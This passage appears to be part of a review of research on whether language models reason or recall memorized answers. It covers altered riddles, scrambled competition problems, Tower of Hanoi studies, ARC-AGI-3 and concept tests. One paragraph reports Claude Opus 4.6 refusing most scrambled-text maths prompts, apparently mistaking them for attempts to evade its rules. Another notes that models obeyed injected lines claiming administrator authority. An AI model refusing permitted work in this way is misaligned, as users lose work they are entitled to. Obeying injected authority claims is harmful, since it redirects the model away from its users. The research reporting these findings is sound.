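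The models tested were older open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families. Variants of medium difficulty typically led to small arithmetic errors, so the search may partly be finding numbers that are hard to calculate with. Still, someone who relies on a model to process thousands of invoices should care about the rare combinations that cause errors as well as average performance.

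### Riddles that have lost their trick

In all these tests, the altered problem still calls for the same kind of solution as the original. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) instead altered famous riddles so that the famous answer no longer applied.

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The trick is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and no trick is needed, since Monday comes three days after Friday. The psychologists call such a question a "riddle riddle". It should be easy for a model that goes by the content of a question, but a model that goes by what the question looks like will still look for a trick.

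One study collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each. Nine models answered each of the 60 riddles, original and altered, ten times. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers, and a person who checked 240 of them mostly agreed with the grades. On average, the models got 84.9% of the original riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones.

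People, unlike the models, did better on the altered riddles. A hundred adults at Princeton University each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones, and got 50.5% of the genuine ones and 80.5% of the altered ones right.

Of the models' errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from treating a straightforward question as a trick question. In another riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish, so a model that still answers "grandfather, father and son" is wrong, because three people with one fish each account for only three of the fish.

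The grading was fairly generous. A model could still get credit for saying that the cowboy's horse was called Friday and that he left on Monday, because that story is consistent. The errors therefore cannot all be consistent but unexpected readings of the problem.

Fascendini and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized the riddles by giving them the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. The last column shows how many riddles the models reproduced almost exactly.

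| Model | Genuine riddles right | Altered riddles right | Genuine riddles reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
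| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones. For individual riddles, when a model's continuation was one standard deviation closer to the original, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered twin were 0.76 times as high. This drop would not be expected if the well-known riddles were merely easier, so the memorized answer seems to have interfered with solving the twin.

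But a model that has memorized a riddle can still solve an altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got 86% of the altered ones right. The psychologists estimate that it looked for a trick in about 3% of its answers to altered riddles, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The main limit of the experiment is that thinking mode was off for all nine models. None wrote a long chain of thought before answering, whereas the people had no time limit. The experiment measures the models' immediate answers and doesn't show how often they would have caught the change if they had worked through the question first. The result still matters to anyone who uses a model in a fast mode.

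The comparison with people has other weaknesses. The researchers discarded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle, but the models had plainly learned many of the riddles, so the comparison on genuine riddles is between people who had to work out an answer and models that may have recalled one. Each person also saw a mixture of real and altered riddles, while the models saw each question in a fresh session. People could therefore have learned from the first few riddles that some had no trick. That may have helped them with a question such as "What do you call a fly with wings?", which sounds like the start of a joke but has the expected answer "a fly".

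Fascendini and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that a trick answer is a sensible guess when nearly every text in this form has one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether this particular question needs one. Their reply seems right for the four fish, where the usual answer contradicts the question, but it is less convincing for the fly.

### Competition problems in scrambled text

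The leading models handle much stranger changes when thinking is turned on. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. They scrambled the text in 13 ways that a simple program can undo, without changing the mathematics.

One change reverses the letters of every word, so that "prime number" becomes "emirp rebmun". Another alternates the words of two problems and asks for the solution to the first. Others write the text around the edge of a rectangle, or in a grid where it runs down one column and up the next. The mildest change puts "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives. The prompt explains the rule in plain English and tells the model to recover the original problem before solving it, except in the "not not" case, where there is nothing to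 decode.

GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its accuracy on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weight reasoning models did much worse. Nvidia's Nemotron-7B lost 53% and Qwen3-30B lost 47%, although both did well on the original problems.

A model is unlikely to score well here by recognizing the text, because the scrambled versions look nothing like the originals. But once a model has decoded the text, it has the original problem, and these problems have been on the web for some time. GPT-5.4's result is therefore strong evidence that it can follow an unfamiliar decoding rule, but weaker evidence about how it does the mathematics afterwards.

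The failures of the open-weight models are ambiguous for the same reason. If a model copies each character of a 300-character problem correctly with a probability of 99.9%, it recovers the whole text without error 74% of the time. At 99% per character, this falls to 5%. Not every copying error would spoil the problem, but a model could lose most of its score this way even if its mathematics had not got worse.

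Open-weight models handled changes that left words whole fairly well. They did worst when a change split words into separate letters, which also breaks up the tokens they usually process. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the 2024 problems fell from 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid to 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

Claude Opus 4.6 had an average drop of 52%, similar to that of the small models, but most of its drop came from refusals. The model declined most of the prompts that required it to manipulate symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training caused it to treat the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. These refusals inconvenience users, but they don't show whether the model could have solved the problems.

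Output limits also make the scores harder to interpret. Each model could write at most 32,000 tokens, and any answer that reached the limit counted as wrong. On the rectangle task, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right, so many of its attempts must have come close to the limit or reached it. Golikov and colleagues describe these attempts as unproductive loops, in which case a higher limit would not have helped. The score doesn't show whether this is true, because it counts unfinished answers as wrong.

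A further test had no decoding step. Each prompt contained several ordinary problems, and only the last was scored. All the open-weight models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, were less accurate on the last problem when they had solved others before it, even though its wording stayed the same.

### Removing the remembered answer

*None of the Others* (2025) proposes another way to block recall, which is to replace the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers". This new option is then the correct one, so a model can no longer succeed by linking the question to a familiar answer and must reject every other option.

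Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) tried this on 16 models in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, and accuracy fell by between 10% and 93%. Several large, widely used models did worse than chance. Models trained to reason had substantially smaller drops, but a model's size was a poor predictor of how much its accuracy would fall.

A score below chance suggests that the models were avoiding the right option for some reason. Exams often include "none of the others" as a filler, and it is seldom correct, so a model that has learned this will avoid it. Such a model is relying on a pattern, but it hasn't necessarily memorized the answer to the question. Some questions also ask for the best available answer, and when that answer is removed, the second best can be defensible. The drops were larger on MMLU, a public set of exam questions, than on a private set, which suggests that the models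 had seen some of the public questions in training.

For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia passages on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, with 12 questions about each. They left the questions the same but replaced the people, places, dates and quantities with invented ones, under rules that kept each passage consistent. For example, if a passage said that 9 injured and 5 dead made 14 casualties, the new numbers also had to add up. Each passage contains everything needed to answer its questions, so a system that reasons only from the text should do equally well on both versions.

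All nine models did worse on the invented versions. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers had changed with the facts, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine, lost 7.8 points. Asking OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for more reasoning effort did not eliminate the drop.

The models rarely went wrong by ignoring the passage and giving the real-world answer from memory. Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to these reasoning questions matched the real one. Familiarity therefore helps the models in some less direct way, which the researchers do not identify. Perhaps a model can use the history of Apollo to catch its own misreadings of the passage, as people presumably do, but has no such check for an invented space program.

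Researchers have also rewritten problems in more convoluted language. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,108 such questions, covering logic, family relationships, number series and directions. Without worked examples in the prompt, accuracy fell by an average of 27% for GPT-5, 22% for o4-mini and 47% for GPT-4o. GPT-5's accuracy on the logic questions fell from 98% to 56%.

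In some of the published examples, the two versions don't mean the same thing, which makes these numbers less alarming. One rewrite replaces "brother" with "sister-in-law's husband", who could also be the man your wife's sister married. Another replaces a father with a "grandfather's only son", who could be an uncle on the mother's side.

A third example is harder to spot. It restates "Humans are mammals" by saying it is false that if something exists that is not an animal, then there is a human who is not a mammal. In logic, denying "if P then Q" means asserting P and denying Q. The new sentence therefore also asserts that something other than an animal exists, which the original does not.

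Borah and colleagues had two people check every pair. They report that undergraduates scored as high as 99% on both versions, so human readers evidently recovered the intended meaning. A model may go wrong by reading the sentences too literally, so part of the drop may be due to the questions rather than the model's logic. Some of the direction puzzles also add detours that cancel out, which makes them longer as well as less familiar.

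The highest level of one family in Golsefid's ladder makes a problem unanswerable by giving it an impossible premise, and the correct response is to point this out. For example, a question might ask how many eggs are left in a carton of twelve after someone removes fifteen. The reasoning model o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini identified the impossible premise only 7% to 8% of the time, and usually just did the arithmetic. The small open-weight model phi4-mini identified it 47% of the time, although it was the weakest on ordinary problems.

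The prompt may have encouraged this by requiring a final number in a fixed format. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same models identified 92% to 95% of the questions that left out essential information. They seem much more likely to detect that a calculation can't be done than that its result makes no sense.

All four models were also vulnerable to added instructions that contradicted the task, such as a line claiming an administrator's authority. A wrong answer in these cases less clearly shows poor reasoning, because the added instruction is part of what the model was asked to do, and Golsefid's test is partly about which instructions a model should obey.

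### Which changes still hurt which models

The strongest models in these studies now lose little accuracy when a problem is reworded, reformatted or given irrelevant sentences. Even scrambling the text lowers their accuracy only slightly if they can reason before answering. Smaller open-weight models still lose much of their accuracy when the text is scrambled, and some lose accuracy when the numbers get larger.

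Other changes still affect strong models. Most of them make mistakes when a question closely resembles a famous one but has a different answer, at least when they reply immediately. Every model in MemoReason scored several points lower when the facts were invented, with or without more effort. On questions with an impossible premise, the reasoning model o4-mini did as badly as an ordinary model, but it is an old model and none of these studies tested a newer one on such questions.

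Several things can lower a model's score on an altered problem without any change in how well it reasons. Researchers could add a control for each.

| What lowers the score | Where it happened | How to separate it from poor reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Larger numbers in the altered version | GSM-Symbolic | Match the sizes of the numbers, or let a program do the arithmetic |
| Refusals | Claude Opus 4.6 on scrambled AIME problems | Count refusals separately from wrong answers |
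| A limit on output length | Open-weight models on scrambled AIME problems | Raise the limit and see whether the score recovers |
| Thinking turned off | All nine models in the riddle experiment | Run the same questions with thinking on |

The last of these could most affect how we interpret the riddle results. If a model that can reason would also often fail with its thinking turned off, a wrong answer to an altered riddle is much weaker evidence of pattern matching.

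The better models appear to compute a great deal, and to do it more reliably on familiar material. A model that could only look up stored answers would not solve thousands of school problems with new names and numbers, or decode a competition problem from a grid of letters. But models also do better when the passage is about Apollo than when it is about a space program that never existed, so their answers depend on more than the content of the question.

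## Do models fail when a problem needs more steps or unfamiliar rules?

Most of the altered problems described so far were about as long as the originals. Longer problems help show whether a model is using a general method or remembered answers. Remembered sums don't help with longer ones, but a general method, such as adding digit by digit, works for fifty-digit numbers as well as for three-digit ones, although it takes longer and leaves more room for mistakes.

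Researchers used this test before reasoning models existed. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested transformers on multiplication and on puzzles such as choosing numbers from a list so that no two are neighbors and the total is as large as possible. For the list 3, 2, 5, 10, 7, the best choice is 3, 5 and 7, even though it leaves out the 10. They suggested that transformers lack the capacity to chain many simple operations. But Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, point out that writing a chain of thought provably extends what a transformer can compute, so this limit need not apply to reasoning models.

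### A puzzle with a thousand moves

Much of the later argument has been about the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes, which start stacked on the first peg from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

A short procedure solves the puzzle for any number of disks. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the middle peg, the largest to the third peg, and then the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks need 7 moves, and ten need 1,023.

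A system that has this procedure can still make mistakes while carrying it out. If it gets each move right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the puzzle with probability *p* raised to the number of moves. With ten disks, it succeeds about 36% of the time at 99.9% accuracy per move and about 90% of the time at 99.99%.

| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99% per move | Solved at 99.9% per move | Solved at 99.99% per move |
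|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

If a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, its success rate can drop so sharply as disks are added that it seems to have suddenly lost an ability, even though it is equally reliable at every move. A collapse can therefore come from occasional errors as well as from the lack of a correct algorithm.

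In small networks, the share of tokens a model gets right can differ greatly from the share of puzzles it solves completely. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained networks on puzzles with up to eight disks and then tested them on puzzles with twelve. One type of network got at least 99.75% of the tokens right, but its success at complete solutions varied with the random starting point of training. Networks this accurate on puzzles longer than those they trained on have learned more than fragments, but they could still score poorly on a test that counts only perfect solutions.

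### What Apple's researchers found

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reports the best-known experiment of this kind. They used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles whose size they could vary, and checked every move with a simulator. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap sides along a line. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

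The researchers compared models that think before answering with similar models that do not, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better, and wrote less. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

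The reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed. The models then began to write less, even though they were mostly far from the token limit.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size. They found this troubling because following a procedure should take less work than discovering one. But a model that had already learned the Tower of Hanoi procedure from its training text would gain nothing from reading it again, and would keep making the same mistakes. The researchers got the same result with Checker Jumping, which they think is less familiar to models. So in both puzzles, the models seem to have trouble carrying out the steps.

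Slips explain the River Crossing results less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, making only about four correct moves before an error. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. Another possible explanation is that River Crossing requires a search, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

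### The replies

Within days, Alex Lawsen answered with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he says Anthropic's model Claude Opus mostly wrote. Lawsen (2025) pointed out that the River Crossing tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three. These puzzles can't be solved, and the models had scored zero on them. Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles from a revised version of their paper, but added that the models had mostly failed starting at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved.

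Lawsen's argument about output limits is weaker. At ten tokens per move, a solution for twelve disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for thirteen takes about 82,000, so only the solution for twelve would fit within the limit. But the collapse came at around eight disks, where the moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that the models stopped before the limit forced them to. He quotes one output that ends partway through, with the explanation that the pattern continues and that listing more would make the answer too long.

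Shojaee and colleagues report that the models typically made their first wrong move long before the end of the solution, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. If the models had only stopped early, the moves they did list would have been correct. The researchers also tested whether random choices were causing the errors by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token, and it collapsed slightly sooner. This rules out random sampling as the cause but not slips in general, because a network can also give a wrong token the highest probability.

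Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. Nearly all their programs worked, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models could evidently state the algorithm, but this is poor evidence of reasoning because programs for this puzzle are standard teaching examples that a model could recall.

*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, without tools, failed River Crossing puzzles and sometimes declared solvable ones logically impossible. When it could run code, it solved a puzzle with twenty pairs and a boat that held four. Its first plan failed in its own simulation, so it switched to one that worked. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also started with a flawed plan, but it ran it anyway and gave an invalid answer. These are single cases, but they show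 a reasoning model using evidence of its own mistake.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then repeated the two most disputed tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each setting. In the Tower of Hanoi test, the model had to give only a few moves at a time, and each new prompt started from the position it had reached. This kept each answer short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often repeating loops of legal moves.

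River Crossing gave the opposite result. On solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got a hundred pairs across with a boat for four. The hardest puzzle was five pairs with a boat for three. This makes sense because with four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets a hundred pairs across in 197 crossings. With three seats, there is no such simple routine and very few sequences work. Gemini could therefore follow a routine for almost two hundred steps without a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to handle long problems.

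### Slips or a missing method?

Apple's results do not fit the idea that the model makes independent mistakes at a constant rate. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first error with eight disks came at about move 40, it was making roughly one mistake every 40 moves. At that rate, it would have solved the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but it almost always solved it. Its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

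This could mean that the model had no general method, but Raju and Netrapalli have another explanation. They propose that small inaccuracies in how a network's attention heads draw on earlier tokens add up over a long text. The network produces a wrong token only when the accumulated error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of ways in which the network can plausibly go wrong. If there are two such ways, it reduces to:

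accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*r* × *c*²))

Here *c* is the length of the task. The next table compares this formula with the case where errors are independent, with both error rates set so that the model succeeds half the time at 100 steps.

| Steps | Success with independent slips | Success with accumulating error |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
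| 400 | 6% | 4% |

With accumulating error, a model can be nearly perfect on short tasks and then deteriorate quickly, without any change in its method.

Raju and Netrapalli tested this on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they numbered ten disks at random, so that a memorized list of moves would be useless, and gave the models a rule for choosing which disk to move. The rule was to write the move number in binary and find the position of the last 1, counting from the right. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, with its last 1 in the third position, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the models had to list more moves, and the formula fitted the decline well.

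The models were given the method, so they cannot have failed for lack of one. The evidence that accumulating noise caused the failures is less firm. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many declining curves, and Raju and Netrapalli say that a version with different assumptions about how errors build up fits about as well. The Spanish result also counts somewhat against their explanation, since short prompts should have kept the noise down. However, a model that sees only the current position has to work out where it is in the plan each time.

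The formula failed completely on one task, ordinary addition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose and fell erratically as the numbers got longer. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model was using different methods for different lengths. When they told it to use a digit-by-digit procedure, its accuracy followed the formula. This suggests that a model can carry out a general method for addition and still not use it consistently unless told to.

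For many practical purposes, the cause of the errors matters less than their frequency. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory has published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that people want an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call this reasoning. Engineers can, however, catch slips by adding checks around the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that completed more than a million steps without a mistake, about as many as twenty disks need. Such checks would help much less if the model could not determine the next step.

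The models in Apple's experiment are now obsolete. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the results were wrong and came from a quirk in how companies trained those models. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onward "do not suffer from this issue", but gave no figures. He added that it would be interesting to revisit the results. The follow-ups have mostly used models from the same period as Apple's. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), for example, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models. Bubeck may well be right, since current models can work on software for hours, but that work usually involves tools and tests that catch mistakes. Kambhampati accepts that newer models have extended, though unevenly, what he calls the "inference horizon", the number of steps a model can follow reliably. He still doubts that they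 have usually learned the algorithm.

### Automata that are not in the textbooks

A short problem can also be unfamiliar. Shelat, Raval and colleagues (*Beyond Memorization*, 2026) asked three models to design finite automata, simple machines that read a string one letter at a time and then accept or reject it. For example, an automaton that accepts strings with an even number of *a*'s needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Each *a* switches it to the other state, and each *b* leaves the state unchanged.

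The researchers collected 90 problems with public solutions and made 180 new ones, writing 60 by hand and generating the other 120 from random machines. All three models answered every factual question about automata correctly. The last column gives their scores when the prompt suggested four ways of constructing the automaton.

| Model | Public problems | New problems | New problems, with suggested methods |
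|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% | 24.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.5% | 59.1% | often ran out of time |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% | 54.0% |

In one pair of problems, every model could build an automaton for strings of *a*'s and *b*'s whose third-to-last letter is *a*, but all of them failed when the fourth-to-last letter had to be *a* and "bb" could not come before any *a*.

Shelat and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the models succeed mainly by memorization, because the new problems were also harder than the public ones. The public problems are standard exercises, whereas the researchers rated 41% of the new ones as hard. For the generated problems, "hard" meant that the smallest correct automaton has at least 13 states. Difficulty is unlikely to fully explain the low scores, since GPT-5.1 solved only about a fifth of the new problems even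 though the researchers rated most of them easy or medium. But Gemini's score almost doubled when the prompt suggested methods, so its first score understated what it could do.

None of the percentages for the public and new problems corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 90 or 180, so the totals may exclude some answers.

When a model failed, the researchers gave it up to three hints, starting with strings that its automaton had wrongly accepted or rejected. On the easy problems, each model corrected more than half of its mistakes after this first hint. On the hard ones, 39% to 54% remained wrong even after the last hint, which identified the exact error. The models could repair a local mistake but often could not keep a large design consistent. This resembles their trouble with long puzzles more than a failure to recognize the problem.

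### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and, without being told the rules, has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels recombine the same mechanics into harder puzzles (*Schema*, 2026). Only 25 of the games are public, and the foundation keeps the others private so that nobody can memorize them.

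The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number needed by people who are also playing for the first time. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides the human number by the model's number and squares the result. If people need 20 actions for a level, a model that needs 40 gets 25% and one that needs 200 gets 1%. A model gets nothing for a level it does not finish. A model can therefore finish some levels slowly and still score near zero. People have solved every game, but a score of 100% is well above the ordinary human level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

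When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation then reviewed 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%). AI coding agents compared the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each public game, and a person checked the findings.

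Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth step that one action turned a container and another poured paint. It never worked out that to copy the picture in the corner, it should turn the container before pouring.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and wasted its actions on that theory. Models make the same kind of error when they look for a trick in a riddle that has been changed to remove it.

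Sometimes a model finished a level without working out the game's rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly treating clicks as a way to teleport its character. The second level required it to push shapes into place, but it kept clicking and never recovered.

The foundation's test setup may have caused some of these failures. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the standard setup deleted a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Losing that reasoning could make it harder for a model to learn from one level to the next. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The foundation replied that a common setup keeps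 comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize has since reported scores on both standard and adapted setups. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on an adapted setup. In two posts, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave November scores on the standard setup of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

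| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | July | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is only partly right to credit the result to the setup, or "harness". The setup accounts for the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, but the best score on the standard setup also rose from 0.50% to 79% in eight months, and better memory settings cannot explain that rise.

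Recall of particular games cannot explain the result either, because the scored games are hidden. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A model that tried out theories borrowed from Breakout would need far more actions. Astra also kept notes in a shorthand it invented for the game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which records a planned sequence of changes to two mechanisms. This is hard to describe as retrieval, even approximate retrieval, unless the term includes working out new rules from observation.

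However, the hidden games are similar in kind to the 25 games that have been public since March. Any developer could have studied those games, built thousands of similar ones and trained a model on them by reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't tell how much of this the companies did. A model trained in this way would have learned a real skill, exploring small worlds with fixed rules, but it might not do as well with an unfamiliar accounting system. ARC Prize itself warns that the games have predictable mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, was impressed by the symbolic notes. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robust this ability is.

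Results from smaller models give some reason for his caution. ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, also uses unfamiliar rules, but the player infers them from worked examples rather than by exploring. In ARC Prize's list of results, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. The squared scoring exaggerates the difference, and an adapted setup might reduce it, but these models' skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle did not carry over to the other.

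## Can a model give right answers without the concept behind them?

Someone who has worked out the rule behind a puzzle can usually explain the rule, spot a wrong solution and make up a new example, as well as solve the puzzle. Most tests of language models, including the ARC-AGI series, score only how well a model solves the puzzle. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust a system even where its answers can't be verified.

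### Stating the rule

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025), Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute asked models to solve puzzles and state the rule for each one. The group used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The researchers gave the grids to OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as rows of digits, with one digit for each color. They then judged whether each stated rule fitted the examples and whether it used the intended concept.

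In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, which Claude stated correctly. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the digit for their color, and removing the first two. This rule happens to fit the examples, but the digits are arbitrary labels, and Gemini's grid was wrong. In another puzzle, the rule is to pick the color in the middle. Claude got the right answer, but its stated rule was to find the rarest digits and take the second smallest.

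The table gives the results when the models could also run code.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

The difference between people and models is less certain than it looks. For about 19% of their correct grids, people gave no rule or one too unclear to classify. If all of these had been shortcuts, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw pictures rather than digits, so they could not have used a rule about digit order. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the digits, but reply that others had taken high scores on the same encoding as evidence of humanlike abstraction. Their results undermine that inference, even if people would take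 the same shortcuts.

A more basic objection is that a model may use a rule it cannot state, just as native speakers can use "the" correctly without being able to explain how. The researchers found that over 90% of the grids they checked matched the stated rule. When the grid is correct, a match is weak evidence that the model used the rule it stated, because the intended rule would have produced the same grid. Wrong grids that match a stated shortcut are better evidence, since the intended rule would not have produced them.

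The models' rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. Using a shortcut on one attempt therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the concept.

When the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of digits, the models often recognized the concept but could not carry out the change, so their accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 produced the correct grid for only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%.

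### Potemkin understanding

Teachers infer a great deal from a few good answers. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumption that makes this reasonable, which is that people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will define it wrongly and also write faulty haiku. The paper describes an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every possible definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0), where *f*\* is the correct interpretation.

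A short exam can therefore be enough. The researchers call a set of questions *S* a keystone if it is a smallest set with this property:

for every interpretation *f* that a person might have, if *f*(x) = *f*\*(x) for all x in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

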